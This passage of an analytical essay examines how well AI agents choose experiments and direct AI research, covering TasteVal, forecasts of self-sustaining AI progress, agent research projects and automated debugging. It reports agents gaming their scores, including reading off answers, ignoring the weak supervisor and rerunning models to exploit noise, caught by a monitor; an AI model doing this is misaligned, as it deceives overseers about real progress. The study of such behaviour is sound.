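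Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. Their tasks need only one H100, scoring usually takes under ten minutes, and the problem is already chosen. They attribute the progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization", and expect that it could slow if further gains require new ideas. They also scored their tasks on a list of 16 features that make real work messy, drawn up by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. The tasks averaged 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for one of METR's own sets of tasks. However, Jaffe and Sherburn assigned the 7.5 themselves, and they say the missing features are among the most important in frontier research.

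The comparison with experts still has meaning despite this objection, because the experts worked towards the same metric as the models. Much laboratory work also has a measurable target, such as finding the optimiser that reaches a given loss fastest. Automated tuning alone doesn't explain the best results, since most of the strong submissions combined several methods.

Jaffe and Sherburn removed the clean score from four tasks to see how much it matters. The models knew a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and they had no validation set. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.

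In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and the results of those tests often predicted the final score poorly. Choosing what to measure is an important part of experimental taste that the ordinary version of TasteVal leaves out.

The experts never attempted the tasks without a score. Their results would probably have fallen too, which would make 0.54 a lower bound on how Opus 5.0 would compare with them under equal conditions. TasteVal overstates what models could do in a laboratory if people cope much better than models without a clear metric, but the comparison would hold if both lose about half their efficiency.

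TasteVal may instead understate the models' potential. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, mostly salary, so a laboratory could give the model far more resources for the same money. Jaffe and Sherburn also did little to optimise the software around the models, and developers may not yet be training directly for experimental taste.

The multiplier also covers only time on one GPU, not compute in general. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same GPU, not in the same time with half as many GPUs. More time lets a Researcher learn from more rounds of results, while more GPUs mainly allow more experiments in each round. A frontier laboratory runs many experiments at once, and nobody has measured a multiplier for that.

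### Putting the trend into forecasts

Forecasters of AI progress have usually had to guess how quickly AI systems will gain research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurement into two existing models of AI progress, expressing the trend in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure of general ability. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain in ECI (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8).

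They call the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". Both calculations allow for models being worse at frontier research than on TasteVal, but assume that the multiplier grows equally fast per ECI point in both. The growth rate could be quite different in frontier research, which uses far more hardware, runs experiments in parallel and often has no quick, clean score.

The first is the AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI will automate AI research and how fast AI will progress afterwards. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), only some of the model's parameters are based on data, and the others are intuitive guesses. Three of the model's creators, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, supported the design of TasteVal.

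In the model, research effort is research taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. Progress gets harder as software becomes more efficient, at a rate set by β. Taste also improves as effective compute grows, where effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, S. Each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste. If hardware and the rate of experiments stay fixed:

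growth rate of S ∝ taste ÷ S^β ∝ S^(m − β)

When m is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The model's creators call this a taste-only singularity, because better taste alone can keep progress accelerating. If β were 1, each doubling of software efficiency would raise its growth rate by 15% with an m of 1.2, or lower it by 13% with an m of 0.8.

Jaffe and Sherburn changed Kokotajlo's rate from about 8 ECI points per doubling of taste to 4.6 and kept his other parameters from August 2026. In 10,000 simulations, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance of it arriving before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

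This also assumes that the rate since GPT-5.2 will continue and that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as problem selection, will improve equally fast. There is little evidence for the second assumption. Fable 5's poor agreement with researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues suggests that models are weaker at judging proposals than at directing experiments, but it doesn't show how fast they are improving at judging proposals. Kokotajlo's figure of 8 points lies within the interval of 3.1 to 8.8, so the measurement doesn't rule out the estimate it replaced.

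The second calculation uses *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or computing hardware. In their model, this happens if:

return to research × increase in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 ECI points. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.154 for one extra point of capability to raise research effort enough to produce more than one further point.

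Cunningham and colleagues think AI is still below the threshold. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 ECI points. That is a gain in log productivity of ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09 per point, though Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They leave research taste for future work, so in their model a more capable AI raises research effort only by making each unit of inference compute (the compute used to run AI researchers) more productive.

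Jaffe and Sherburn add a second effect, in which better taste makes each unit of experimental compute more productive. A doubling every 4.6 points is worth ln(2) ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.151 per point. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes:

γ × share of spending on AI researchers + 0.151 × share of spending on experiments > 0.154

γ measures how much the quality of AI researchers matters compared with their number. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3, based on older studies. If a laboratory split its spending equally between AI researchers and experiments, γ would have to exceed 0.157 to meet the condition. Jaffe and Sherburn say 0.21 is enough for almost any split, so most of Cunningham and colleagues' range would meet it. At the slow end of Jaffe and Sherburn's interval, one doubling every 8.8 points, an equal split would require about 0.23.

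They also assume that Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of γ excludes the benefits of experimental taste, which would otherwise be counted twice. They further assume that AI directs every experiment, with no research money going to people. If people, AI researchers and experiments each received a third of the spending, progress would sustain its own acceleration only if γ exceeded 0.31, which is above the estimated range.

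Cunningham and colleagues also show how the objection about metrics could limit such an acceleration. Suppose that AI improves only some of the necessary algorithms, perhaps those that are easy to test, and that the compute costs of the two groups add up. If A₁ is the efficiency of the algorithms AI can't improve and A₂ is that of the others, overall efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, overall efficiency is 0.5. However much AI improves A₂ alone, overall efficiency can never exceed 1, so it would at most double before progress stalled.

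## AI agents on open-ended research and inside AI companies

TasteVal supplies a fixed problem and a quick score. Whether AI can improve anything beyond the algorithms that are easy to test depends partly on how well it directs research without such a problem and score. The evidence comes from records of real work at AI companies and from experiments in which agents run a project for days.

### Choosing the next step in a real session

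Anthropic studied sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a direction that sent the session off course for a while. It showed several Claude models only the work before that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

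Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The gap of 13 points is about twice its standard error, so the models probably improved.

Neither figure shows that a model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Suppose a model and a researcher are equally good, and the quality of their choices varies independently from moment to moment. The model would win 75% of comparisons in the half of cases where the researcher did worse than usual, and 25% in the other half. So a model that won 64% of comparisons at the researcher's bad moments could still have worse judgement overall.

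Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If a share q of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong, then:

model's overall win rate = 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This exceeds 50% only if more than about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours, which seems unlikely. The calculation is rough because the 20% figure covers several models and many decisions must fall between the two groups.

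The judge also knew where the researcher's step had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have caused a detour too. This hindsight would favour the model when the researcher's step had gone badly and the researcher when it had gone well, so some of the difference between 64% and 20% may come from the method of judging.

### Nine agents on a problem with a score

Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

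In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. A weak model with half a billion parameters labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters without seeing the correct labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each attempt by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

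gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that got the strong model to 70% would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, far more than two people could in a week, and they could invent methods, while the people only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions to the scoring server, which makes it easier to find a method that suits the test set by luck.

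People chose the problem and how to score it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. The team also gave each agent a different, vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score. These short directions therefore seem to have raised the agents' score by nearly 0.3.

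The scores also had to be checked, because agents sometimes gamed them. On a mathematics version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. On a coding version, an agent ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. The researchers disqualified both. Only a person or another system that knew what the score was for could tell that these weren't solutions.

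The agents' best method carried over well to mathematics, where it scored 0.94, and less well to coding, where it scored 0.47. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method uses the strong model's leanings to correct the weak model's labels, and on the production data those leanings were too faint to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the leanings too crudely. This was one trial of one method, so the failure is only weak evidence about the agents' other ideas. Proxy runs have the same problem, though, because a method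 can exploit something particular to the small models and datasets used to find it.

Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of taste by trying many ideas. That is plausible for this problem, where each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The earlier calculation about ten ideas showed that good prediction adds little when a team can test every idea accurately. Anthropic's suggestion is much less plausible for decisions about a main run, because nobody can try a main run a hundred times.

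### Agents against 28 researchers' proposals

In August 2026, Anthropic released a larger comparison with people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, saw its score, and tried again.

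Each method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of possible improvement it achieved. An automatic check disqualified any method that damaged the model's general abilities too much. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. They could spend up to eight hours on a proposal, which the team implemented and tested with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours.

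However, the researchers and the agents did different tasks. The researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores inflates the agents' figure, and they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The scoring method also put first drafts at a disadvantage. It used a geometric mean, which is zero if any component is zero, so an idea that achieved half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero.

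Averages make the agents' lead over the researchers look larger than it was. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But according to the same summary, the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. That would mean at least one researcher did far better than the human average without any feedback.

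Chen and colleagues also tested whether human direction helps. They started 30 new runs, each from one human idea. The agent had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it after a fair try. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

Human ideas still contributed to both kinds of run. Each began with a survey of published research, nearly all of it presumably by people, and the agents relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published technique. When the team removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this compares single runs. One researcher's idea added nothing noticeable to what the agents had already read and could learn from dozens of quick tests.

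It is harder to reconcile with the April project, in which different starting directions helped a great deal. By August the agents had a newer model, a different task and the survey, any of which could have made human direction less important.

A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent re-ran the same model to try to get a higher score from noise. This is the best-of-ten problem again, except that the agent deliberately sought a false improvement.

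Chen and colleagues ran one test under conditions closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and reached a safety score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full training. Unlike in April, the agent ran its experiments on the large model itself, so its results did not have to transfer from a small one. But it was optimising for the same type of audit that produced the score, and the researchers did not check whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning.

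### Research questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent and asked researchers who had written the original paper to grade the result. They call this method a shadow evaluation.

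One question was whether someone can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects, without access to the correct answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, GPUs for experiments and access to the web. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections.

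The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU-hours and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents failed later, when they had to decide what the results meant and what to do about them.

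The agents gave up on ideas after weak tests. The agent studying personality planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to the alarm, mostly on data with artificial changes, and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could gain an advantage from the model's internal workings. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original question, called this "a huge leap".

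A small calculation shows why he objected. Suppose there was an even chance that one of the six approaches worked, and that the agent's test would miss a working approach half the time. Even if all six failed the test, there would still be a one in three chance that one of them worked. The right response would have been to test the most promising approach more rigorously.

The agents also misjudged which criticisms mattered. A second copy of the model reviewed the drafts as a conference referee would, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews mentioned many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, such as hand-picked data, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools.

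Finally, neither agent started again when it should have. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no fundamental change to their approach after that. David Africa, who co-wrote the personality paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though their own reviewer was still rejecting the papers.

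The agents' judgement was sound in other respects. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. Helper agents reported something false in five cases, and the main agent caught it each time. When a late result seemed to reverse the alarm paper's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

To see whether the model or its software caused the problems, the researchers gave the alarm question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own agent software. It improved on Opus 4.8 by finding a dataset with real changes on which to test the alarm. But its experiments were also too small, and it made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left when it began to scale one up.

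Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders had reasons to be unsympathetic. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several are co-authors of the evaluation, and the paper discloses that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. But the agents' own reviewers found many of the same faults, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

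The lack of a human comparison is a bigger gap. The original authors had spent months on their papers, and nobody knows what they would have produced in six days. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had no good answer. A person might also have written a weak paper under those conditions, but probably wouldn't have submitted it with half the budget unused.

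The August agents and the agents in the shadow evaluations both ran on Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why the first group succeeded and the second failed. The most obvious explanation is that the August agents had a score, from which they learned within an hour or so whether to keep going with an idea. Agents in the shadow evaluations had to work out whether their own experiments had been fair tests. But the August agents also began each attempt in a fresh session with notes on what they had tried, while the agents in the shadow evaluations lost track of their instructions as their records grew longer. Better software might therefore fix some of what looks like poor judgement.

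In the TasteVal tasks without a visible score, Opus 5.0 could still build a test to imitate the hidden one. A conference paper has no hidden score, so the agent has to decide what a convincing answer would look like. Opus 5.0 is also newer than the models in the shadow evaluations, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat with stronger models.

### Who directs research inside the companies

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide when to scale up.

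By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. This ratio measures the agents' running time and doesn't show who makes the decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using categories from Epoch AI that run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the text in August. That fits the company's account but is weak evidence for it, because an agent can write thousands of lines of code to carry out a decision that takes one sentence to state. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all the planning.

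How often people step in is more informative. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. But OpenAI used an AI classifier to label which tasks succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably more common in open-ended research. OpenAI also counts managers and people who build infrastructure as "researchers". Outsiders can't check any of these figures against the records.

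In June, Anthropic similarly reported large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals. It also said its staff now have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue, so choosing between them may have become more important as experiments became easier to run.

Anthropic also argues that slow progress in problem selection might not hold AI back much, because ideas as important as the transformer come years apart and most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues suggests otherwise, since two changes account for most of the gain. If that is roughly right, a company that automated all the incremental work would still depend on whoever finds the next such change.

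None of the experiments with agents tested this ability directly, since people supplied the weak-to-strong problem, the ten behaviours and both NeurIPS questions. The clearest evidence that it can lag behind study design comes from political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that graders usually preferred the newest models' study designs to those in a leading scholar's published papers, but mostly preferred the scholar's questions. The human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better, so it is unclear what a model would have to learn for its questions to be preferred.

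## How choosing experiments compares with automated debugging

In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents repaired rented machines that kept crashing, but then misjudged the results of their own experiments. Similarly, in AI development more broadly, automated debugging (AI agents finding and fixing faults in code, infrastructure or training runs) became routine while people were still choosing most of the experiments. Both tasks consist of forming and testing hypotheses, so it isn't obvious why debugging should be so much easier to automate.

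### One bug and one idea

Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, and found that an obscure debugging flag triggered the crash. Claude then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks it would normally have taken two to three days.

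A loop like this has four steps: reproduce the fault, isolate its cause, fix it and confirm the fix. Claude didn't need a good theory about which setting was responsible. If one of 30 settings caused the fault, 30 short tests would be enough to find it, and switching off half of the remaining candidates in each test would find it in about five. To confirm the fix, Claude only had to repeat the test that had shown the fault.

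Hugging Face's decision about NoPE began in a similar way. The team picked an idea, designed a proxy run, compared the results and adopted the change. But the team did not then confirm the decision, because that would have taken a second main run without NoPE.

Even a second main run would only have shown whether NoPE helped. To learn whether NoPE was the best idea to test, the team would also have needed results from experiments it never ran. There were ten candidates and each ablation took 290 GPU-hours, so testing the other nine would have taken another 2,610 GPU-hours and answered the question only for small models. A researcher needs this comparison because the chosen experiment has to be better than the alternatives, whereas an engineer who is debugging can stop at the first fix that works.

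### What makes a crash easier

| Feature | Fixing a crash | Choosing an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop the crash | Often open, since the team must decide what to improve |
| Check on success | Run the same job again | Compare with runs the team never made |
| Time to feedback | Often minutes or hours | A day or two for a small ablation, months for a main run |
| Cost of an attempt | Often one short job | About 290 GPU-hours for a SmolLM3 ablation |
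| Past examples | A huge public record of code fixes, often with tests | Mostly published successes and private logs |

These features matter for training a model as well as for using one. A developer can take an old bug from a public project, let a model attempt a fix, and reward it if the project's tests pass. SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, uses real bug reports in the same way. According to Anthropic, models went from solving a few per cent of the benchmark's problems to nearly all of them in two years, although they may have seen these public bugs in training.

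A clear goal and a quick check also help with engineering tasks other than debugging. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, so the comparison between models is more meaningful than the 52-fold figure alone.

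Some experiments are closer to the left-hand column of the table. For example, a small ablation with a reliable score gives quick feedback on a fixed goal. On experiments of this kind, TasteVal, which separates designing experiments from coding them, found that the best models matched or beat strong experts.

### A forecast from 2024

Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) is the full report of Epoch AI's interviews with eight AI researchers. All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. Owen rates debugging as easier to automate partly because people can verify a fix, so reliability is less crucial.

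In debugging, verification helps make up for a model's unreliability. Suppose a model fixes a bug in 76% of attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 94% of the time, and the team could rerun the job to see which one worked. If the same model recommended the right experiment 76% of the time, and its two recommendations differed, the team would have no quick way to tell which to follow. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that fails to fix a bug once is likely to fail again, but the team can still check each fix more easily than each recommendation.

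The researchers disagreed about how quickly AI research would be automated. Two expected that within five years, agents would write code and run experiments from descriptions in ordinary language. Two expected only a modest effect on AI research, and the other four were in between. When Owen asked about an AI that could carry out a well-defined experiment, such as replacing one component of a model and testing the result, one researcher said it would automate 60% of their time, while another expected it to save only hours or days in a project of several months. A third estimated that debugging takes perhaps 70% of coding time, if it includes everything after the code first fails to work.

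The five years end in August 2029, but the predicted order has held so far. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, while people still chose most of the goals. Progress has also been faster than most of the eight expected. One had called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but even a doubling would far exceed that bound.

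The other half of the forecast, that hypotheses and analysis would stay mostly human until 2029, looks less secure given how well the best models did on TasteVal. But the results don't refute it, because every task came with a problem to solve. Even if AI takes over this work sooner than the eight expected, they may still have been right about which kind of work it would take over first.

### How far debugging has come

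Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds when its staff use it for coding. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic gives the crashing upgrade as its example of this kind of problem.

The measure has weaknesses. Another copy of Claude judges each session, and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. A judge from the same family of models could overlook the same mistakes as the agent. The mix of work also changes from month to month. Staff may give Claude harder problems as it improves, which would hide some of its progress, or they may learn to avoid problems it can't solve, which would exaggerate its progress. The success rate also doesn't cover the choice of problem, because a person makes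 that choice before the session begins.

AI is especially useful for bugs that people would never get round to fixing. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

Claude seems to be weaker at spotting bugs before they cause trouble. A reviewer has no failure to reproduce and has to imagine what might go wrong. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, though the engineers who wrote the code had missed all of them.

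Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories to track automation across all of AI research. The list is modelled on a database that economists use to break down about 1,000 American jobs. The paper rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts under close direction. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

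One group of tasks in Epoch AI's list covers monitoring training runs and catching and fixing problems. The list is also unusually detailed about decisions that need taste, such as whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI could make them. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It hopes researchers will eventually track the share of tasks that are automated, but a simple count would give every task equal weight, even though a bad decision to scale up a recipe can waste far more compute than a crashed job.

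### Bugs that need research judgement

The table describes a fault that stops a program. One of Owen's respondents pointed out that code is much harder to debug when it gives wrong results without throwing an error, and thought that an AI that could find such faults would be "infinitely more useful".

OpenAI encountered a fault like this while training GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of OpenAI's video about the run, quotes the team's account. The engineers were tracking several problems whose symptoms seemed distinct. They discussed possible causes and voted on which was most likely, and the true cause got the fewest votes. It was a bug in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, an open-source library used throughout AI research.

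OpenAI used its own code for most operations and relied on PyTorch for a few rare cases. According to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), another summary of the video, the PyTorch function tried to access memory it shouldn't have, but only when the data contained certain uncommon patterns. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the consequences as silent errors that took extensive work to isolate. An engineer eventually noticed that OpenAI's run was using a code path that most users probably never hit. Once the team fixed the bug, the other problems disappeared.

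Rare crashes, like some of those in GPT-4.5's run, make it slow to confirm a fix. If a job crashes on average once every thousand steps, it has a 37% chance of getting through the next thousand without a crash even if the fix did nothing. The team would need about 3,000 steps without a crash to bring that chance down to 5%.

The vote doesn't show that the engineers had poor judgement. Many developers use torch.sum, so someone would probably have found an obvious bug in it already, and unlikely explanations are sometimes true. But a vote on the likeliest cause ignores how long each one would take to check. Suppose one cause is 60% likely and takes six days to check, while another is 5% likely and takes a quarter of a day. Checking the unlikely one first saves 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 days on average and costs 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. In general, if there is a single cause, the team should check first whichever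 has the highest value of:

probability that it is the cause ÷ time needed to check it

Choosing an experiment involves the same kind of estimate, with compute instead of time. So deciding which hypothesis to pursue in a hard debugging case is a form of research judgement.

Engineers also have to decide how many faults they are looking for. With GPT-4.5, one fault caused many symptoms. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes with more than one cause, in a system at OpenAI that ChatGPT uses to search for data while answering questions. Engineers spent days studying individual crashes, assuming they all had the same cause, but there was strong evidence against every explanation that they or ChatGPT could think of.

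The engineers then decided to look at all the crashes together, and had ChatGPT write a script to classify every one from the previous year. The crashes fell into two groups, one caused by a single faulty machine and the other by an 18-year-old bug in an open-source library. The engineers had earlier ruled out the code containing the bug because some crashes had happened where it wasn't running, but the faulty machine had caused all of those.

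The library bug could explain more than a dozen crashes a day, though it at first seemed too improbable. It could cause a crash only if a signal interrupted the program within a window of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Signals came every 10⁻² seconds, so the chance of a crash was about 10⁻⁸ each time the program handled an internal error. One overloaded machine could handle 10⁴ such errors per second, which meant a crash about every 10⁴ seconds, or nearly three hours, and there were many machines.

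Bronson considers building the data set the most important step, more important than detailed knowledge of the software. ChatGPT wrote the script, but only after people had decided they were asking the wrong question. An AI system might make that decision in another case, but we can't tell from one incident how often that would happen.

Both investigations still ended by confirming the cause. GPT-4.5's outstanding problems disappeared after one fix, and the crashes in the other case stopped when engineers removed the faulty machine, even though weeks of stress tests had failed to reproduce them. Engineers can therefore see afterwards which hypothesis was right, and a developer could train a model on such records. They can rarely be as certain whether they were right to skip an experiment.

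Before any of this can start, someone has to notice the bug. SmolLM3's loss was falling normally despite its seed bug. In the GPT-4.5 video, the team compares judging a run's health from noisy signals to "reading tea leaves".

### The case for infrastructure

Some engineers think debugging is harder and more valuable than choosing experiments. Jiayi Weng built OpenAI's infrastructure for reinforcement learning in post-training. In *Jiayi Weng on OpenAI & AI Infrastructure*, an unofficial machine translation of an interview with the Chinese-language podcast WhynotTV, he argues that ideas are easy to come up with and that what matters is how many of them a laboratory can test correctly in a given time. He suggests that a team that fixed every bug might not even need to change its algorithm. He also quotes a colleague who finds it harder to teach a researcher engineering than to teach an engineer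 research.

Weng expects AI to replace researchers before infrastructure engineers, the opposite of what Owen's respondents predicted. But his reasons match the features in the table. AI infrastructure makes up almost none of a model's training data, feedback on it is slow, and attempts cost a lot. A simple ablation, he says, needs only a short loop and a choice of data, so AI can automate it. Owen's respondents were also unsure whether AI could run training across many machines, because much of the necessary knowledge isn't in its training data. Weng and the respondents agree on what makes work easy to automate, and differ partly because Weng has small experiments and very large systems in mind.

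The torch.sum bug supports Weng's argument, since one wrong function caused a set of problems in an enormous run. His own account of OpenAI's early work on training models from human feedback fits it less well. The score the team was trying to raise would climb and then slowly fall as the model learned to exploit the scoring system. Benchmarks were too noisy to show which checkpoint was best, so staff talked to the models and voted. Better infrastructure would have produced checkpoints faster, but someone would still have had to decide what made one better than another.

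Weng also makes an exception for a few people with long experience, such as a colleague who had worked on OpenAI's models since GPT-1. He thinks others in the field develop a sense for research after some years, so he may see judgement as common rather than unimportant. He also prefers, as he puts it, to "sell shovels", and his own work would gain status if he were right.

### What cheap debugging does to the value of choosing

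An interviewer summed up Weng's philosophy as going from 30 experiments a week to 300, and Weng more or less agreed. With ablations the size of SmolLM3's, 30 a week would keep about 52 GPUs busy around the clock, and 300 would need about 518. Better software can prevent job failures and reduce processor idle time, but those savings would not cover most of the additional 466 GPUs.

Running more experiments also brings diminishing returns if a team wants only the single best idea. By the best-of-n rule, the best of 300 ideas is on average about 1.4 times as far above the mean as the best of 30. If the team can instead adopt every idea that helps, and the gains add up, ten times as many tests could bring nearly ten times the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues found that gains partly overlap, so the actual benefit is probably between these two cases.

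Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. If coding and debugging take up half of a project's time and become ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8 times

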